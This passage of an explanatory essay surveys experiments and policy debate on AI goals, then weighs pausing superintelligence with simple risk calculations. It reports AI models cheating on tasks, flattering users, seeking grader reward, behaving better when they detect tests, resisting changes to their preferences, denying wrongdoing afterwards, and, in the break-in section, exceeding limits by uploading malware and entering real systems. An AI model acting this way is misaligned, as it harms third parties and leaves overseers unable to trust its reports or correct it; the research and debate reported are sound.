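These experiments show that a developer can change a model's character without meaning to, but not that the new character would last in a much more capable system or guide long plans as well as short answers.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

To have a goal, a model needs preferences that fit together. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to pick the first.

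They then looked for circular preferences, like those of the agent that kept swapping tea, coffee and juice. If a model chose at random between each pair of drinks, there would be eight equally likely patterns, two of them circular, so its preferences would be circular 25% of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome *x* an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

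Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap as large as the square root below it gives about 84%. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest value more than 60% of the time.

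Larger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because developers train their models on much the same text. It may not be a sign of moral convergence, since some of the shared preferences are hard to defend. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

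Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences had changed, as we would expect from the story of Gandhi and the pill. They were more opposed to gaining power by force too, which the argument for catastrophe doesn't predict.

However, the models only had to state preferences, without giving anything up for them. The main test also required them to answer "A" or "B", even if they had no preference. A person who answers a questionnaire consistently may still behave quite differently when something is at stake. The results make it harder to dismiss talk of AI preferences as a figure of speech, but we can't infer from them what a model would do with real power.

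### Testing for instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tested language models for instrumental goals using InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks on tendencies such as evading shutdown, hacking computers and pretending to have good aims. A second AI model judges whether each answer shows the tendency being tested. In one early trial, a model whose only task was to make money tried to copy itself.

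Alparslan and colleagues gave these tasks to one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training:

| Point in training | Answers showing instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| After copying sample answers | 25% |
| After learning which answers are preferred | 38% |
| After 200 steps of reward for correct answers | 46% |
| After 800 steps | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The last number was not the highest, which suggests that rewarding success does not always make a model seek survival and power. A larger version of the model also improved, from about 36% to 22%. But the high point in the middle is uncertain, because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers there, compared with 88% of the final answers.

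The training rewarded correct answers to problems a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming. Power is little help with a mathematics problem, so there was no particular reason to expect this training to encourage the model to seek it. Rewarding an AI for running a profitable business might produce a different result. The test also measures only what the model writes, and writing about avoiding shutdown is much easier than avoiding it.

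### Training on approval

Some training comes fairly close to Hibbard's plan to reward machines for making people happy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings rewarded flattery because people tend to approve of answers that praise them.

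OpenAI could correct this because the flattery was obvious and the company still controlled the model. Subtler flattery would be harder to notice. Flattery is still common enough that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures it in new models. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17% on the flattery test, where lower is better.

The episode doesn't mean that GPT-4o wanted anyone to be happy. A user praised for a bad business idea may give a thumbs-up today and lose money next year. If a more powerful AI learned to seek approval for its own sake, it would have a reason to control how people rated it, and their happiness would matter only if it affected the ratings.

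When two copies of Claude talked to each other with no particular task, they usually turned to philosophy and consciousness, according to the report Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. Many conversations then became exchanges of gratitude and spiritual joy, and some ended in near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state and had not deliberately trained the models to reach it.

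The conversation may have escalated because each copy answered warmth with slightly more warmth. That is a simpler explanation than the one Pearce might hope for, that AIs left to themselves would drift towards happiness. We also can't tell from blissful words whether the model felt anything. Even if it did, the copies were sharing bliss with each other, which is different from trying to make people happy.

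### Working for the grader

A model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned that graders reward honesty, while OpenAI's leaders want the task finished at any cost.

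Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not finish its task without it. The researchers measured the difference

(share of promises broken when graders reward finishing) − (share broken when graders reward honesty)

A model that ignored graders and cared about its developers' wishes would give a negative number, because it would break fewer promises when the leaders wanted honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results for two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time in one case and 24% in the other, a difference of 16 percentage points. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 points.

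In another example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the request suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered "4".

These versions of o3 had not yet had safety training, so customers never used them. The researchers can't tell whether the model sought good marks as a final goal or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. But the experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model for success can teach it to seek the reward. This also makes other tests harder to trust, because a model that seeks good marks will do well on an honesty test if it expects honesty to earn them.

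If a very powerful AI's final goal were to get high marks, the result might be much like the paperclip outcome. The AI could give itself perfect marks forever, and people would matter to it only if they could interfere.

### How often do models cheat?

By late 2026, several groups were measuring how often AI models cheat. Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios containing ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which it cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, a model had to free space on a shared computer. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

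The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, even though all these companies train their models in broadly similar ways. This weakens the hope that capable models will be honest by default, but it also suggests that developers can do a lot to prevent cheating.

Results depend heavily on the test. The British government's AI Security Institute gave five models security exercises with strict limits on what they could do. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 broke the limits in 14.1% of its 475 runs, and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, most didn't admit to doing anything wrong.

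A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it gives a reason not to assume that a low score will carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

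InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the Anthropic models Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. In another set of tests that peralice describes, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. So neither set of tests measures a fixed level of dishonesty that a model shows in every situation.

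Models also pick up cheating from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves. Of the agents that could see no earlier work by teammates, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate cheat successfully. On a new problem with no bad example in view, 70% of the agents that had seen cheating cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen it. A company that tests a single copy of a model may therefore underestimate how often a large group of copies would cheat.

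The rates show that these models often learn to get the rewarded result in ways their makers would reject. But cheating is not the same as wanting power or wishing people harm, just as a student who copies homework may only want to finish it.

### Four break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it open.

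In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious program to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use other people's payment details and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the program, and Mythos 5 used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

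This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody had trained the model to seek cryptocurrency, but it did so because money would have helped it finish the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

The models were not simply indifferent to harm, either. One of them stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. Mythos 5 carried on, repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran the episode, Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet. With weaker evidence, it admitted that it might be doing real harm but carried on. Anthropic also showed other copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the episode, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The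 task seems to have biased the model's judgement of the facts.

In a simulated version of the episode, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to say how much safer they would be in reality.

Such severe incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as bad. But it had no warning of them from its tests before release, which suggests that the behavior of a much more capable model may also be hard to predict. An AI that pursues an assigned task with too little regard for harm could be very dangerous even if it has no strange goal of its own.

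### Steady aims or a hot mess?

The model that stopped its attack may have done so by luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI failures are mostly inconsistent like this, or whether they look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

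Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have the same total error, but the first model is consistently wrong and the second is what Hägele and colleagues call a hot mess. They define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

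Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 answers to each. Models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and sometimes less, on the hardest. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine carrying out a plan against us.

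This and Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more consistent preferences can both be true. A model can give consistent one-letter answers about what it prefers and still stray from its goal during a long task, just as people can know what they want but be bad at getting it.

Incoherence can rise without a model becoming more erratic. If its squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. On open questions about safety, the researchers measured how much the wording of the answers varied, but answers with very different wording can express the same aim.

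More importantly, most of these tasks had a correct answer, and the researchers believe training rewarded the right thing. They warn that when training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently. That case matters most for the cheating and flattery we have seen. Variance would also be little comfort if an AI had many chances to do something irreversible. An AI with a 1% chance of attempting a disaster on any given day would probably attempt one within a year.

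### Human-like or alien?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that models inherit many human-like motives from human writing. He thinks later training mostly selects among the characters a model can already play, and doubts that it tends to produce a machine with one narrow goal. He still thinks things could go badly wrong, for example if a model imitated the rebellious machines in science fiction or decided that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals.

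Emergent misalignment fits this view well, as does the Anthropic experiment in which strict rules against cheating made the model behave worse. Amodei's explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions concludes that it is a bad character and behaves like one, while a model with permission to cheat does not. An AI that worked like this would be much more like a person than a paperclip maximiser is.

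Yudkowsky and Soares think that training instils strange preferences that nobody intended. Their main example is our taste for sweet things. Natural selection led our ancestors to eat food that gave them energy, partly by making them enjoy sweetness. Their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Someone who had watched only our ancestors could not easily have predicted this, because nearly everything sweet they ate also gave them energy. In the same way, an AI might seem to want what its makers want until it has enough power to create something it likes better.

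They also don't accept that a machine that can imitate kind people must be kind. An actor can play a drunk convincingly while sober, and a model may similarly predict what a kind person would write without being kind itself.

The experiments support Amodei's account of how today's models usually behave. When their training goes wrong, they tend to flatter, cheat, make excuses or play the villain, all of which people do. If their motives are human-like, they are also more likely to have the slight kindness that Christiano hopes for. This is a reason to think that an AI built by current methods is less likely to have a goal as worthless as paperclips than one with a randomly chosen goal.

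But a motive that looks human in ordinary life can have alien results when its owner is powerful enough. Students often want good marks, and they can get them only by satisfying a teacher. An AI with the same motive that could take control of the marking would no longer need to satisfy anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what happens then, and the models in these experiments could not take that control. The models' good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction, just as our ancestors' diet was only weak evidence about what people would eat once chemists could make artificial sweeteners.

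## What should policy and alignment research do, depending on the answer?

Governments and companies must decide how fast to build AI before anyone knows what a very powerful AI would do with the goals it gets from training. Yudkowsky bases his advice to them on two propositions that Arbital draws from the orthogonality thesis. The first is that people can build a good AI, and the second is that they can also fail, and that an AI with bad goals will not then decide to be good.

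Some people think that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, whatever its makers want. If they are right, alignment research is a waste of time because a good AI is impossible, and the only safe course is to build no powerful AI at all.

Other people think that even a paperclip maximiser would come to value all sapient life. If they are right, alignment research is unnecessary, and delaying AI only postpones cures for diseases. Capping an AI's capabilities could even be dangerous, because it might stop the AI's development before it was wise enough to be kind. This was roughly Yudkowsky's view before 2003. But if an AI with bad goals keeps them, its makers have to get the goals right before it is too powerful to stop, and that may take a long time.

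### When is it worth waiting?

A simple calculation shows how confident in moral convergence someone would have to be to prefer speed. Count a future in which AI turns out well for people as 1, and one in which it turns out badly as 0. Let *p* be the chance that an AI built without alignment work turns out well, *q* the chance after such work, and *c* the share of the value that people lose by waiting for it. Building at once is better only if

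*p* > (1 − *c*)*q*

Suppose alignment work would give an 80% chance of success and waiting for it loses 5% of the value. Building a careless AI now is then better only if *p*, the chance that it turns out well, is above 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Someone who thinks moral convergence is as likely as not, and expects nothing good from a careless AI without it, has a *p* of 0.5 and should wait. If one in five careless AIs would turn out well even without convergence, *p* rises to 0.6, which is still below the threshold.

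In fact the case for haste is weaker than this, because convergence would also rescue an AI whose makers had been careful but failed. Let *m* be the probability of convergence and *s* the chance that alignment work succeeds without it. Then

*q* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

With *m* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.6, *q* is 0.8, as before. But anyone who becomes more confident in convergence has to raise *q* as well as *p*. If *s* stays at 0.6 and careless AIs turn out well only through convergence, haste is better only for someone more than about 92% sure of convergence.

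Alignment work might also be much less effective than this. If *q* is only 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.285, which makes hurrying easier to justify. But someone this pessimistic about careful work will usually be even more pessimistic about careless work, and if *p* is 0.1, waiting is still better. Not building the AI may be better than either. If life without superintelligence is worth 0.4 on the same scale, it beats a 30% chance of a future worth 1. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this position in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They want humanity to build superintelligence someday, but only after humanity has greatly improved its understanding.

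### What do researchers expect?

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities.

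*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that most researchers in the same survey were optimistic, yet between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three, but many bad outcomes fall far short of extinction.

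We can't use any of these figures as an estimate of *p*, because the researchers were predicting what will happen after whatever alignment work people do. One person might answer 5% because she trusts that work, another because he believes in moral convergence, and a third because he thinks AI will never be that powerful. Only the second has given a reason to hurry. The 2023 answers also came before most of the cheating and break-ins that developers have since found in their models.

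Individual experts disagree far more than the averages suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero. The surveys are good evidence that worry about extinction is common among researchers, but not of how likely it is.

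### What does waiting cost?

About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If a good superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, then about 0.7% of the people now alive die for each year of waiting. On this measure, a *c* of 0.05 represents a wait of about seven years.

Bostrom, who popularized the paperclip example, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). People who will otherwise die of old age may reasonably choose a dangerous operation. If they have 40 years left on average and would live for 1,400 if the operation succeeded, even a 3% chance of success would give them an expected 42 years.

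Bostrom calculates that, on assumptions like these, launching a superintelligence would raise life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 97%. One critic compared this to a deal that kills 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replied that he wasn't calling such a risk acceptable, and that the simplest version of his model leaves out important factors, such as how people share the benefits.

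The 97% figure also comes from comparing a launch with never launching. If people could raise the chance of success from 3% to 50% by waiting ten years, about 7% of them would die in the meantime, but average life expectancy would rise to about 650 years. In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause at that stage would let researchers test the actual system instead of a weaker one. But they would have to contain it during testing, and Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

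He counts only the interests of people already alive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. For someone who cares equally about future generations, *c* is close to zero for any wait we are likely to consider, because a good future might last millions of years. Almost any improvement in the odds would then justify the delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and so has a personal interest in medical progress, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

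The people who decide may not weigh these interests as everyone else would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more. An ageing chief executive could therefore have good personal reasons to launch an AI when delay would be better for humanity. The model also implies that spreading safety techniques may not always make people safer, because such actors might respond by launching sooner.

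### How much risk is growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how high a chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The economist Charles Jones has studied the same trade-off and found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops improving people's lives.

Suppose that being dead is worth 0 and living on today's income is worth 4. The largest risk worth taking is then

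1 − 4 / (value of life after the growth)

If life is worth 4 + log *y*, where *y* is future income as a multiple of today's, every doubling of income adds the same amount of value. Making people ten times richer raises the value of life from 4 to about 6.3, which justifies a 37% risk of killing everyone. But if life is worth 5 − 1/*y*, the same growth raises its value only to 4.9 and justifies a risk of about 18%. Under the second formula, no increase in income could justify a risk above 20%, because life is never worth more than 5.

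Most people would find the second formula more believable, since a billionaire gains little from a hundredth house. Jones found that longer lives change the result, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. The strongest argument for haste is therefore medical. It supports medical AI in particular, and a company might be able to speed up drug research without building a system powerful enough to take over.

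### What should alignment researchers work on?

The most ambitious aim is to give an AI exactly the right values, so that people could safely leave it in charge forever. Fragile values make this very difficult. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral views to the railway lines around San Francisco. Several lines share the same track through the city, so any train will do for a short trip, but the lines end in quite different towns. Moral views mostly agree about everyday cases such as theft and charity, but a powerful AI would follow one view far beyond the cases where they agree.

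Hardly any human would meet this standard either, which suggests that designers should avoid giving an AI so much unchecked power rather than try to make it perfect enough to deserve it.

They could do this by building an AI that accepts correction. Suppose that each attempt to give an AI acceptable values has a 40% chance of success. If the AI won't let anyone change it, people get one attempt. If it allows them two corrections, and they notice every failure, their chance rises to

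1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

This is difficult because the AI would have to accept changes that would make the future worse by its own standards, which Gandhi refused to do when he was offered the pill. An AI that accepted correction from anyone would also be dangerous if the wrong person controlled it, so people would have to decide who was allowed to correct it.

Developers can correct a model only if they notice that something is wrong, so researchers also need to find out what goals a model has. Suppose that half of all powerful AIs have bad goals, and that a test catches 90% of these without failing any good ones. Only about 9% of the AIs that pass will then be bad. If the bad ones can recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, about 44% of those that pass will be bad, which is little better than having no test. Some current models already behave better when they know they are being tested,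 so researchers need ways to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

Checking what goals AI models have would be useful whoever is right about moral convergence. If intelligence improves goals, careful checks should show better goals in more capable models even when developers have done nothing to produce them. The absence of such a trend would be a reason to go slowly. The checks would also help show whether alignment work was succeeding, which nobody can now judge with much confidence. Checking is therefore a better first investment than trying to perfect an AI's values.

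A more modest aim is to make sure that even an AI with mostly alien goals has a little kindness. This might be much easier than getting all its values right, and could save many lives if everything else failed. But Christiano, who thinks some kindness is likely, still gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. In the calculation, suppose a slightly kind AI would leave people a life worth 0.1. With *q* at 0.8, adding this kindness raises the value of careful work from 0.8 to 0.82. That is worth doing if it takes little effort, but researchers would gain more by raising *q* to 0.85. They would also have to avoid a near miss, such as an AI that wanted people to exist but didn't mind if they suffered.

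### Whose goals should the AI have?

An AI could do exactly what its makers wanted and still be a disaster for everyone else. Pearce gives the example of classical utilitarian researchers, who could endanger anyone who didn't want to become hedonium. A company run by such people would be more dangerous if its alignment research succeeded than if its AI never worked.

Even people who seem to agree may want opposite futures. Carlsmith points out that negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering, have much in common with classical utilitarians, often including their style of thinking and the blogs they read. Yet a classical utilitarian with unlimited power would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty.

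People worried about extinction often find this discussion frustrating and compare it to a fight over a poisoned banana, because it makes no difference who chooses the AI's goals if nobody knows how to give it any. This is a good reason to work together on the technical problem, but solving it might not be enough. If alignment work had a 90% chance of giving an AI its makers' goals, and those goals had an 80% chance of being good for people in general, *q* would be 0.72, not 0.9.

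### Would AI successors be a loss?

The calculation so far has treated any future without people as worthless. Some prominent figures in AI disagree. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, since humans replaced earlier forms of life and it is arrogant to think ours should last forever. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist".

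Let *v* be the value of a future in which AIs have replaced people, compared with 1 for a future that is good for people. Building at once is then better only if

*p* + (1 − *p*)*v* > (1 − *c*)(*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*)

With *p* at 0.5, *q* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.05, this requires *v* to be above about 0.84. So even someone who thinks AI successors would be worth half as much as a flourishing humanity would have good reason to wait.

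Yudkowsky and Soares would also be glad to see humanity share the universe with strange new civilisations. On If Anyone Builds It, they reply to Sutton and Page that a carelessly built superintelligence probably wouldn't create any. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want other conscious minds to exist. It could wipe out alien civilisations as well as ours. In a story by Soares, an engineer is reassured that an AI's values will be complex, but the AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with complicated puppet shows that nobody is there to watch.

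Sutton is right that humans need not be the last or best form of intelligent life. But to conclude that replacing them with AIs would be no loss, he would have to show that the AIs would have lives worth living. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that, and assuming it does is the same mistake as expecting every intelligent machine to be kind. Killing billions of people who want to live would also be a terrible wrong, even if their successors flourished.

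### If rivals don't wait

A company that waits may find that a competitor has already built the AI. Let *r* be the chance of this, and suppose that the competitor's AI turns out well with the same probability *p* as one the company could build carelessly today. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *c*)((1 − *r*)*q* + *rp*)

With *p* at 0.5, *q* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.05, waiting is better as long as *r* is below about 91%. But if the company thinks its rivals' AI has only a 20% chance of turning out well, it should wait only if *r* is below about 46%. If each company thinks it is more careful than the others, they may all race even though each would prefer that they all wait.

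Many people who build AI say they are in this position. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have now signed. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

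### The November proposals

On 30 November 2026, the heads of the two best-known AI companies proposed ways to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk from building AI isn't fixed but depends mostly on what builders and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. In the calculation, people can choose how much to raise *q* while they wait, but a delay has no value if nobody uses it for safety work.

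Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He proposes legislation requiring companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous training and releases. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

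Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

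*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of these measures for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
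| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all office work (Lifland) |

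The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The waiting periods also have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would not. These forecasts depend on one group's uncertain model of how fast AI would speed up its own development, but the basic reasoning is sound, because holding up one step of the work delays the result only if the rest can't continue without it.

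Short delays also do little harm. Even if every death during a 126-day delay is counted against it, the delay loses only about 0.25% of the people now alive. If the chance of a good outcome would otherwise be 80%, the delay is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance above 80.2%. Critics of Amodei's plan therefore have a better case that it is too weak than that it would take too long.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. They say people should keep building smarter AI but also keep control of their own future. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

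OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words, where the model gave the *i*th word a probability of *Pᵢ*, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *Pᵢ*)

A limit on how low a model's perplexity can go would make sense if more capable AIs are more dangerous, but not if they are kinder. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and a lower score is better. Perplexity measures only ability, so a kind AI and a paperclip maximiser could have the same score. OpenAI's plan therefore depends mainly on the safeguards it requires. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

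### Would the rules be fair, and would they be enough?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that risk assessments and audits cost a small company about as much as a large one, so Anthropic could easily pay for them but a firm with many small, specialised models could not.

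This is a reasonable worry about how to write the rules, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. A law could deal with much of the worry by covering only the most capable models, although VandeHei and Allen note that smaller models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Sacks argued in September that developers should be responsible for making AI safe, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". But a developer that fears its rivals may not wait as long as it thinks it should, which is why these companies are asking for rules that bind everyone.

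Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall far short. He thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. Making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

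Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful builders can make the risk very small. The criticism is fair, since the companies' own tests have repeatedly failed to predict how their models would behave. Amodei's reluctance to pause is easier to defend if a rival government would use the time to overtake everyone else, which might happen under an agreement that nobody could enforce.

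Others have proposed much longer delays. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require every relevant company and government to cooperate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. About 10% of the people now alive would die during a 14-year wait. The delay would have to raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to above about 56% to be worthwhile, if we assume that the chance is 50% on the present course and that superintelligence would arrive almost at once without the delay and, if it went well, save all of those people. Anyone who thinks 14 years of research would raise the chance by more than this should favour the delay, if other countries would keep to it.

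Governments have so far done much less. In late September the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.
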